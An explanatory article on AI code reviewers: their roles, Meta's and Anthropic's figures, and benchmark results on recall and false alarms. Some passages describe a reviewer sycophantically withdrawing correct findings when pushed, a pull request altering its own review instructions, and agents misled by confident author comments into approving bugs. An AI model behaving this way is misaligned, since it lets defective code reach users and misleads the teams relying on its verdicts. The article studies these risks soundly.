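# Whether AI-assisted code review helps or hurts software teams

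## What code review is for and where AI enters it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. The practice began as a formal procedure called "code inspection", which Michael Fagan of IBM published in 1976. The author and reviewers sat in one room and went through the code together. This took a lot of effort, up to three percent of a project's total according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper that argues against human inspection altogether. Most companies have since moved to a lighter process, in which reviewers read the change on a web page when it suits them and write comments beside the lines. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of this reading, and at some companies they do all of it for some changes.

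### One change, from author to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a customer who spent exactly £50 complains about a delivery charge. A developer finds that the program waives the charge only when the total is greater than 50, not when it equals 50. She corrects the line in her own copy of the code and runs the automated tests.

Her tools then produce a diff, a listing of the lines that the change removes and the lines that it adds. Here there is one of each. She submits the change as a pull request, which is a proposal to alter the shared codebase, with a short description ("Fix delivery charge at exactly £50") and the name of a colleague who should review it. (Engineers at Meta use the word "diff" for the whole proposal and "landing" for its acceptance. Their figures appear below in the ordinary terms.)

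The colleague reads the diff and comments on particular lines. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer ends the review by choosing one of three options: "comment" gives feedback without a verdict, "approve" signals that the change is ready, and "request changes" marks problems the author should deal with first. Suppose the colleague remembers that the shop's mobile app has its own copy of the delivery rule, which the diff doesn't show, and requests the same correction there. The author adds the line, he approves, and she merges the pull request. This makes the change part of the shared code, and customers get it with the next release.

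Real reviews are often about this small. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change modified 24 lines, and more than a tenth modified only one. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer, over 80% needed at most one round of corrections, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. Developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week on reviewing. Google's process was unusually quick (earlier research had found medians of roughly 15 to 20 hours at AMD and Microsoft), but the figures give a fair idea of how much work review took before AI wrote much of the code.

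### What the reading is for

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft in 2012, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject and found that only 14% concerned defects. Most of those were small logic errors, like the one in the delivery rule. Comments on improving code that already worked, such as by making it more readable or deleting unused parts, were twice as common as comments on defects.

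The number of comments probably understates how much review reduces defects, since one comment in a hundred may prevent a disaster. Some of the effect also comes before anyone comments. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) list as one benefit of review that developers keep to a higher standard when they know their peers will look at their code.

Review is also meant to keep code maintainable, so that the next person can understand it and change it safely. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed the early employee who introduced review at Google, who said the main aim was to force developers to write code that others could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Research software engineers, who write programs for scientists, seem to hold a similar view. In the survey reported in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025),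 about 92% agreed that review makes code more maintainable and 85% that it reduces bugs, though these are practitioners' opinions that nobody checked against the code.

Review also spreads knowledge. The colleague who read the delivery fix now knows where the rule is in the code and can repair it when the author is on holiday. Sixteen of the 17 people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned learning, unprompted, as a reason to review. One manager valued review for training "backup developers" in areas that only one or two experts understood. This benefit builds up over months and is hard to see in any single pull request, so a team could lose it for some time before noticing.

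Finally, an approval makes a second person accountable for the change. Google requires another engineer to check that the code is appropriate and "does what the author claims it does". Managers at Microsoft liked that nobody could change the code secretly. If the delivery fix breaks the checkout page, two people can explain what they expected it to do.

### Why teams brought AI in

For decades, code review kept pace with code writing, and hardly anyone had to plan for it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani says this was because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test code by themselves from an instruction, now write it faster than senior engineers can read it.

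The clearest numbers come from Meta, where Adams and colleagues report that over one year, significant lines per human-landed change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to coding agents. If both averages cover the same set of changes, the average developer was sending out about three times as many lines a month as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. The paper does not give the size of that fall, but some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

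Meta is one company, with more automation than most, but the direction looks the same elsewhere. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis by DX, a firm that studies developer productivity, in which the median pull request grew by 64%. Hiring people to review all this code would be expensive, and they might not want the job. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. An AI reviewer is also fast. GitHub says its AI assistant, Copilot, usually finishes a review in less than 30 seconds, while even at Google the median wait for a first response to a very large change was about five hours.

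A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, gives a rough idea of adoption by November 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe took part, and 325 finished the questionnaire. About 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% called review capacity the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI review tool and has an obvious interest in the finding that human review is a bottleneck. For that reason, and because the answers are impressions rather than counts, they deserve less weight than Meta's logs. In an earlier LeadDev report from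 2026, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025. The two surveys are separate, so the difference between 28% and 47% should not be read as growth.

In the November survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code rather than every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

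### Where an AI reviewer can sit

An AI reviewer here means a large language model, working alone or as several cooperating agents, that reads a code change and reports problems, called findings, or gives a verdict. The same model can do much more good or harm depending on how its output is used.

AI review carries the least risk when the author runs it privately, before anyone else sees the change. If the model misses the mobile app's copy of the delivery rule, the colleague reviewing the change may still remember it. The main danger is that a clean result makes the author careless. If the same AI system also wrote the code, it may misread the task the same way twice. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, would not rely on the agent that generated the code to do the final check.

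An AI reviewer can also comment on the pull request alongside the human reviewers. Copilot does this by default, leaving a "comment" review that does not count towards the approvals a team requires before merging. Its mistakes then take up other people's time, because somebody has to read each finding and work out whether it is right. A lack of comments can also be a problem if it leads a human reviewer to skim the code. If a tool reads replies to its comments, an author may be able to persuade it to drop a finding. Copilot does not see these replies, so it avoids that risk.

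Meta uses AI to decide which changes a human must read. Its system, RADAR, first applies fixed rules, such as excluding open-source code, and then uses a statistical model to rank changes by how likely they are to cause trouble. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. A language model then reads each qualifying change. It must classify every part as a safe kind of edit, such as removing dead code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a human. An author whose change passes can merge it at once and have a human review it afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter check, no human reviews it. Errors have different consequences here than when AI only comments on changes. A false alarm sends a harmless change to the ordinary queue, whereas a missed defect goes into the product without a human reviewer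 to catch it first.

The last position AI can take is approver. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot can give approvals that count towards merging. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. When it is on, Copilot's approval satisfies a review requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's documentation. New commits cancel the approval. If a project turns the feature on and requires only one approval, a change can merge without a second person having read it.

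When an AI reviewer can approve changes, anything that influences its verdict could help bad code get into the shared codebase. The description of the change may be one such influence. Copilot also reads a project's custom review instructions from the version of the code that the author is submitting. This lets a team test new instructions, but it also means that a pull request can change the instructions for its own review, which matters little if the AI only comments but more if it can approve. It is also unclear who is accountable for the result. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. Developers in Houck's research did not want AI to take final accountability, and teams disagree about whether to allow it.

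The same model can fill more than one of these positions. Meta's language model writes comments for authors and also makes the accept-or-reject decisions for RADAR, so a weakness that is tolerable in one use may be serious in the other.

### How to tell whether it helps

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer finds defects. Recall is the share of defects that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of its findings that are real defects. Suppose a pull request contains four defects, and an AI reviewer reports five findings, three of which are real. Its recall is three out of four, or 75%, and its precision is three out of five, or 60%. The other two findings flag correct code and are called false alarms.

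A reviewer that flags every line has perfect recall but is useless, so makers of these tools usually have to trade recall against precision. More context can sometimes improve both. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model with access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing about defects that nobody reported.

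Neither number measures how the model and the people using it affect each other. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. An AI reviewer is being sycophantic if it correctly flags the delivery rule, then withdraws the finding when the author insists that the code is fine. Automation complacency is a person's tendency to check less carefully because an automated system is also checking. A tool with good recall could therefore leave a team no better off if the drop in human attention offsets what the tool catches.

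So the right measure is the number of defects that escape the whole process, human and machine together. Few teams can measure this. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said they track no review metrics at all. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because a team that adopts AI review has often begun to write more of its code with AI at about the same time. The useful comparison is between the same team doing the same work with and without the tool, to see whether fewer defects reach users and how much time and understanding the team loses.

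## How many real defects AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI reviewer they tested reported about 72% of the known bugs in a set of open-source changes. A month later, in *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best reviewers in their test reported about a third. Both results can be right because the two teams tested different models on different kinds of bugs.

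### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer usually gets the diff, the pull request's title and description, and access to at least some of the surrounding code. The simplest kind is a single model that reads this material once and lists the problems it finds. Newer products divide the work among several agents, each a separate run of a model with its own instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched one such product, Code Review, in March 2026.

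According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, several agents first examine the change at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. In the online shop's delivery fix, which changes "greater than 50" to "50 or more", one agent might search the code for other copies of the rule and find the one in the mobile app. Another might identify a possible rounding error, because if the shop stores totals as decimal fractions, a basket worth £50 could come out as 49.999 and still miss the threshold.

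These are only candidates at this stage. Other agents check each one against how the code behaves, and they discard the rounding theory if the shop stores totals in whole pence. In the process that Anthropic's own engineers use, several checkers vote on each candidate (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). The system then removes duplicates, so the developer gets one comment about the mobile app problem even if three agents found it.

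Next it ranks the surviving findings by severity. "Important" means the author should fix the bug before merging, "nit" means the problem is minor, and "pre-existing" means the bug was in the code before the change. The mobile app's rule would probably get that last label, even though it may be the comment the developer most needs. Finally, the system posts a summary on the pull request and a comment beside each line where it found something, but it doesn't approve pull requests.

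A review takes 20 minutes on average, costs $15 to $25, and uses more agents for larger changes. By default, the agents look for bugs that would break the product, and they ignore formatting and missing tests. A team can change how the agents review code with a file of instructions, for example by requiring them to cite a particular line for every claim about the code's behaviour.

Because the agents read beyond the diff, they can find old bugs the author had no reason to look for. While reviewing a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Code Review found a mistake in neighbouring code that was silently wiping a store of encryption keys every time the system synchronised. Reading beyond the diff can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer at Anthropic that spent most of its effort on code the change hadn't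 touched.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly all its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the launch announcement, states that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before the company adopted the tool and 54% afterwards. Among pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5 each. Among those under 50 lines, 31% did, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings incorrect.

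These are a vendor's figures about its own product. Even from a neutral source, the rise from 16% to 54% would show only that more pull requests get comments, not how many defects the comments caught or how many got through. The pull requests may also have changed, since the code written per engineer at Anthropic had tripled over the previous year.

The figure of under 1% is a much weaker claim than a precision above 99%. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code*, a company spokesperson defined "marked incorrect" as "an engineer actively resolving the comment without fixing it". The figure therefore leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignore when they merge. If the tool posts 1,000 findings, and engineers fix 500, ignore 492 and actively dismiss eight, the share marked incorrect is 0.8%, even though nobody acted on nearly half of the findings.

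Even a fix doesn't prove the finding was right, because an engineer may make a harmless edit when that is quicker than working out whether the comment is correct. The measure can also undercount correct findings, since an engineer may dismiss one about a bug that isn't worth fixing. The tool has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but rating is optional, and the people who click are probably not typical.

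None of these numbers measures recall, the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. Anthropic describes a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, which Code Review flagged as critical and which the engineer admitted they would have missed. Successes like this one can't show how many similar bugs the tool missed.

Wang reports a measure closer to what teams care about, the share of merged pull requests that the team later had to undo. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that share fell by more than 40% from June to September 2026, while the number of merged pull requests more than doubled. This is also vendor data, and the AI reviewer was only one of several checks that could have contributed to the fall, alongside automated tests, a separate security review and gradual releases.

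### How researchers build a test from old bugs

Measuring recall requires a set of changes with known bugs, which a software project's history can supply. Suppose a pull request from two years ago introduced the shop's faulty delivery rule. A customer complained, a developer fixed the rule, and the fix shows which line was wrong. Git, which most projects use to record their history, can show which change last touched each line, so researchers can trace the faulty line back to that pull request.

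The researchers then restore the codebase to its state at that time and delete the later history, which would reveal the bug. The AI reviewer reads the old pull request without any hint that it contains a bug. If one of its findings describes the £50 error, the researchers count a hit. The reviewer's recall is the share of all the pull requests that score a hit.

This method can trace a bug to the wrong change, for example if someone later reformatted the faulty line. The test also includes only bugs that people eventually found, so recall on the rest is unknown.

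Precision is even harder to measure, because a comment may be correct even if it isn't about the known bug. In *CR-Bench*, the first version of their benchmark, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reported precision of 3% to 5%. They counted a comment as a hit only if it described the one known bug in the pull request, so 5% precision doesn't mean that 95% of the comments were false alarms. When they counted every valid suggestion, 48% to 84% of comments were useful.

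### CRBugBench: from 48% to 72% in five months

Yang and colleagues asked whether a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews the code with little human supervision, was practical yet. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,800 review tasks, including 1,000 from 98 open-source repositories (projects' stored code and history) in five programming languages and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a rival to Anthropic's product through GitHub, but the best model in their test was Anthropic's.

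Half of the open-source tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before merging. The other half contain a bug that got through review and someone reported later. The researchers started with 1.4 million discussion threads and 195,000 pull requests that looked like bug fixes, then used fixed rules and language models to remove matters of style, vague reports and wrongly traced bugs. They checked 40 of the final bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable, so a few of the tasks are probably unfair, and even a perfect reviewer might score a little under 100%.

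Each reviewer in the main test was a single agent running in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. It could read the whole repository and run code. It had to rank its findings by severity, and only the top five counted. Three language models from different companies decided by majority vote whether a finding matched the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, their decisions agreed closely with the researchers' own.

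| Model | Recall, bugs that human reviewers caught | Recall, bugs that escaped review | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44% | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 48% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 56% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 72% | $2.97 |

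Between February and July 2026, average recall rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5. Recall was still rising when the study ended, so it is probably higher for the newest models.

The column for escaped bugs matters most to a team that already has human reviewers. Human reviewers missed these bugs, so each one the AI reports is a gain. Opus 5 would have reported almost two thirds of them, at about three dollars a review.

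Yang and colleagues also calculate that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs and that humans and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%. Human reviewers had, by the benchmark's design, caught all of the bugs in one half and none in the other, so they would score 50% however good they were. The combined figure is the average of 100% for the first half and Opus 5's 64.2% for the second. It assumes that people would find just as many bugs if an AI also reviewed the code, which may not be true.

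### Where the agents miss bugs

The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of a change's size, its type and the kind of bug. A bug in a change one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale) had about 41% lower odds of being detected, which would reduce a 70% chance of detection to about 58%. Bugs were also harder to detect in changes that mixed several kinds of work, such as source code, tests and configuration.

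Agents were also less likely to catch defects in changes meant to fix an earlier bug, with odds of detection roughly half those for new features. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing a fix concentrates on whether it works and looks less for new bugs it might introduce. If they are right, a change like the delivery fix needs more careful review than its size suggests.

Agents had 2.6 times the odds of detecting a bug when it was visible in the diff itself. They were also better at finding severe bugs than minor ones, and poor at finding usability problems. Human reviewers, by contrast, were relatively good at noticing code that would be hard to maintain and relatively weak at finding severe bugs.

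Recall was up to 25.5% lower on the two private repositories than on the open-source projects. The private repositories averaged more than 100,000 source files, against about 3,000 for the open-source projects, and only 23% of their bugs were visible in the diff, against 46%. That difference in visibility explains about a fifth of the drop. The researchers attribute much of the rest to the need for business and project knowledge that a model can't get from public code.

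Another possible reason is that the models were trained on some of the open-source bugs, whose reports and fixes are public, but certainly not on the private code. Two repositories from one company are a small sample, but most companies' code is also private, so the lower numbers are probably the better guide for them.

The agents' logs give some clues about how they fail. About 75% of their steps were spent reading and searching the code, and only about 8% running it. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than the other leading models, which sometimes helped. In one task it installed the necessary developer tools and built a small test to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether making agents run more code would raise recall in general, but trying a basket of exactly £50 would immediately show whether something like the delivery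 rule works correctly.

Most of the bugs the agents missed were in files they had opened. Across the six leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the file that contained the bug and 80.2% produced a finding about that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. In a few cases, the agents accepted faulty code because they were misled by a confident comment or description from the code's author.

### Which designs find more

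A team can raise recall by paying for more computation. When Yang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, from lowest to highest, recall went from about 36% to 57% and the cost rose 23-fold.

Changing the instructions was far cheaper. Copilot's standard prompt limits the model to important findings. The researchers wrote a version for a more comprehensive list, still ranked by severity. Recall within the top five rose by 5.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same cost, and by 5.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 at 10% more. This worked because the models rank findings well. In the main test, 89% of the correct findings were among the top three, so a longer list seldom pushed the real bug out of the top five.

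The new prompt did not improve Opus 5's results. Opus 5 already wrote longer reviews than the other models, and the researchers suspect that developers have trained newer models to do this. A team that tunes its instructions for one model may therefore have to retune them for the next.

Using several agents raised recall less for the money. With GPT-5.6 Sol, multi-agent setups raised recall by an average of 2.8 points at 3.7 times the cost. The best setup pooled five independent reviews and gained 4.7 points at about 5.5 times the cost. When one agent divided the job among others, recall rose by 6.0 points for escaped bugs but fell by 3.7 points for bugs that human reviewers had caught.

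Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a similar result from a different task. It compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs in software, and the simplest methods worked best.

This seems to be only limited evidence against products like Anthropic's Code Review, which uses many agents and costs five to eight times as much per review as Opus 5 did on CRBugBench. The two prices are for different pull requests, and part of Code Review's price covers checking possible bugs to remove false alarms. CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, so it would record only the gain from a comprehensive prompt that finds 5% more bugs, even if that prompt also produced many wrong comments.

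### Why CR-Bench-v2 finds only a third

Pereira and colleagues at Nutanix, a cloud software company, built their benchmark from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, much as Yang and colleagues did, and kept the bugs that a language model judged careful review could have prevented. The full benchmark has 584 tasks, but they ran their tests on a verified subset of 174, more than half of which come from two projects.

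They tested four models, each in two ways. In the first, the model read the title, description and diff once and wrote its comments. In the second, which they call Reflexion, the model then criticised its own review and looked for what it had missed. The best results were 33.7% for GPT-5 mini and 33.0% for GPT-5.2, both with Reflexion.

GPT-5 mini happens to be in both benchmarks, which makes it possible to see where most of the gap comes from.

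| Benchmark | Model | Bugs counted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | Claude Opus 5 | Caught in review and escaped, in equal numbers | 71.9% |
| CRBugBench | Claude Opus 5 | Escaped only | 64.2% |
| CRBugBench | GPT-5 mini | Escaped only | 33.4% |
| CR-Bench-v2 | GPT-5 mini | Escaped only | 33.7% |

The choice of bugs explains a small part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Every bug in CR-Bench-v2 escaped the original review, whereas a human had noticed half of the open-source bugs in CRBugBench, and those are easier to find. Leaving them out lowers Opus 5's score from 71.9% to 64.2%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the models tested. Pereira and colleagues tested none of the strongest models of 2026, and replacing Opus 5 with GPT-5 mini lowers the CRBugBench score to 33.4%.

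The last two rows match almost perfectly partly by luck, because the test conditions differed. On CRBugBench, GPT-5 mini could search the repository and run code. On CR-Bench-v2, it had no tools and worked from the diff, but it went through the extra rounds of self-criticism. Without those rounds, it found only 23.4%.

The matching rules probably don't explain the gap, and if anything they favour CR-Bench-v2. Yang and colleagues counted only the top five findings. Pereira and colleagues counted a hit if any comment identified the bug or was directly related to it, and GPT-5.2 with Reflexion wrote about nine comments per pull request.

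The claim that AI reviewers find a third of bugs fairly describes older or cheaper models reading a diff without tools, but it is out of date for the best reviewers now available.

CR-Bench-v2 still shows how much ratings of review comments depend on the judge. Pereira and colleagues had three language models assess the same comments from GPT-5 mini with Reflexion. One rated 42% of them useful, another 79% and the third 98%. The models agreed more closely on how often the reviewer had found the known bug, with estimates from 28% to 37%. Human experts also disagreed. When three of them labelled 60 comments, any two agreed on only 48% to 75%. A company that advertises the precision of its reviewer should therefore say who judged the comments and under what rules.

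The two versions of the benchmark give opposite results on whether pushing a model to find more bugs makes its comments less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in both, Reflexion lowered GPT-5.2's share of useful comments from 84% to 66% in the first version but raised it from 82% to 90% in the second. The instructions to the reviewer or the judge may have changed between versions. Either way, the size of this trade-off seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

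Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist. On average the judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that saw only the comments could easily conclude that the tool was working well. The same caution applies to Anthropic's figure of under 1% marked incorrect, since a reviewer can make few incorrect comments and still miss most defects.

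### Can a model review its own code?

Many organisations in the survey Kerner reported let AI agents review code that the same agents wrote, even though an agent that misread the task when writing the code may misread it again when reviewing. Anthropic's engineers have a second Claude agent read the diff without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. That should keep the reviewer from following the writer's reasoning, but it can't fill gaps in knowledge that both agents share.

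*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code, and it had to return either the original draft or a complete corrected program. Hidden tests then checked whether the draft and the final program worked.

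The researchers counted fixes and regressions separately. A fix turns a failing draft into a working program, and a regression turns a working draft into a failing one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
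| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts just by rereading them, so a model can find many of its own mistakes. Claude did slightly better, repairing 26 of the same 33. Neither reviewer improved Claude's drafts overall. Claude fixed three and broke three, while GPT-5.5 fixed three and broke 13.

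The reviewer's strength relative to the writer and the number of mistakes the writer has left to find seem to matter most. Claude spent more than twice as long on each draft as GPT-5.5 (86 seconds against 39) and may already have caught most of the errors that careful reading can reveal. Xiang and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. They also read some of the changes by hand and found that when a review helped, the reviewer had tended to fix one detail and keep the rest. When a review did harm, the reviewer had often thrown out a working method and started again.

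The 13 regressions probably overstate the danger in ordinary code review, where an AI reviewer comments on a pull request and its author can reject bad suggestions. In this experiment, the reviewer's program replaced the draft automatically, which is closer to what happens when an agent applies its own review findings without asking anyone.

The experiment also leaves out the kinds of bugs that proved hardest in CRBugBench, because contest problems fit in a single file and have no surrounding codebase. At least one fix only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program. The study covers one pair of models and 116 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gain from Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's code is clearly statistically significant, but the loss from GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude's code only just reaches the usual threshold.

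### How far different models' findings overlap

If two models miss different bugs, a team should gain by using both. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in Anthropic's internal process is Claude. In the personal logs paddo offers as evidence, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them.

That rate is striking, but it comes from one developer's projects, and the count alone isn't enough to conclude that using a different model made the difference. A second review by Claude might have found many of the same bugs, because language models give somewhat different answers each time they run, and any second review is likely to find something new.

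Yang and colleagues compared pooling three independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol with pooling one review each from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Compared with a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol, the three reviews by that model raised recall by 2.4 points on the bugs that humans had caught and 4.6 points on the escaped ones. The mixture of models raised it by 1.2 and 3.8 points. The differences between the two approaches are small enough to be chance, but they don't support the idea that mixing models is better.

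This measures overlap only indirectly, because another agent merged the three reviews into one list and may have dropped correct findings. Other results in the study suggest that models do find partly different bugs. Models with higher overall recall sometimes missed bugs that a weaker model had caught, in up to 8.9% of cases. When Opus 5 was the stronger model, the figure was at most 1.2%, so adding an older model would probably catch few additional bugs.

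The evidence favours using the strongest model available as the reviewer, even if the same model wrote the code. A second model from another company may still be worth paying for on important changes. A team could test this by running the second model and a second pass of the first model on the same pull requests, then counting the real bugs each finds that the first review missed.

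## False alarms and the harm they do

For every false alarm, someone has to spend time establishing that the code was fine. The share of an AI reviewer's warnings that are false alarms depends on how often it flags sound code and on how much of the code is defective.

Suppose a team submits 100 changes, 20 of them defective, and an AI reviewer flags 12 of the defective ones (60%). If it also flags 20% of the 80 sound changes, it raises 16 false alarms, and 12 of its 28 flags are right, a precision of 43%. If it flags 61% of the sound changes, it raises about 49 false alarms, and 12 of about 61 flags are right, a precision of 20%. The reviewer catches the same defects in both cases, but in the second the team has to investigate about five changes for each real defect instead of a little over two.

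The defect rate and recall in this example are made up, but the two false-alarm rates are close to those in a March 2026 study and a November replication. Precision also falls as a team's code gets better. If only five of the 100 changes are defective, the reviewer that flags 20% of sound changes catches three bugs and raises 19 false alarms, so about one flag in seven is right.

### Asking a model to explain and fix

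The March study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), tested whether five language models could tell if a short Python function did what its written description required. It used more than 700 tasks from three public collections of programming problems (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), with a correct program and a buggy one for each task. The models had to judge from the text alone, without test results. They worked under three sets of instructions, which asked for only a yes or no, a yes or no with a short explanation, or a verdict followed by an explanation of any fault and a fix.

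One might expect a model that has to justify its verdict to judge more carefully. Instead, all five models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix, on all three collections. These are the results for HumanEval:

| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
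| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% |

The models also tended to accept fewer buggy programs, but for GPT-4o the increase in false alarms outweighed this benefit. On MBPP, asking it to explain and fix cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

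Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. In another 14% it added a requirement that wasn't in the description, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, and in 12% it misread the description. In the online shop's delivery fix, a model might add a requirement that the code handle other currencies, or report a false boundary error by claiming that "50 or more" should be "greater than 50". Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a model to ignore style would not have removed most of these false alarms.

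### What an audit of the answers changed

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the same programs with the same instructions. When the models had to give explanations and fixes, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in Jin and Chen's results. Both figures rely on the original labels, so wrong labels can't explain the gap. Better models are the obvious explanation, but the settings and system instructions also changed, and Farrag can't separate the effects.

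Farrag then checked whether the programs labeled correct were correct, and found that the MBPP tests in Jin and Chen's published files define their checks but never run them. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 buggy ones. Farrag also found that the 533 MBPP programs labeled correct are only 91 different programs, each appearing about six times, so one wrong label can count against a model repeatedly. GPT-4o's jump from 184 to 451 rejections therefore involves at most 91 different programs.

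Farrag ran all the programs against the strongest public tests and set aside those whose labels the tests contradicted or couldn't confirm. This left 1,036 programs, including some Java translations that Farrag had added. Further checks, mostly on "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected, exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. One program in the collection was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. In the last systematic round of checks, Farrag confirmed 39 defective programs. In 29 of those cases, a model that rejected the program had named the defect, so the benchmark had scored a correct finding as a false alarm.

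| Study and labels | Rejected, verdict only | Rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after the further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The original study's main finding holds in a weaker form. All six of Farrag's models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix, and on the original labels the proportional rise was similar in the two studies (1.37 times against 1.45). The impression that an AI reviewer rejects most of the correct code it reads does not hold, at least for current models. The rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in programs that models had rejected and probably missed some in programs they had accepted. The row also leaves out programs that fail only at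 numeric limits, such as when a number grows too large for Java to store. Counting those as correct raises the two rates to 5.0% and 8.7%.

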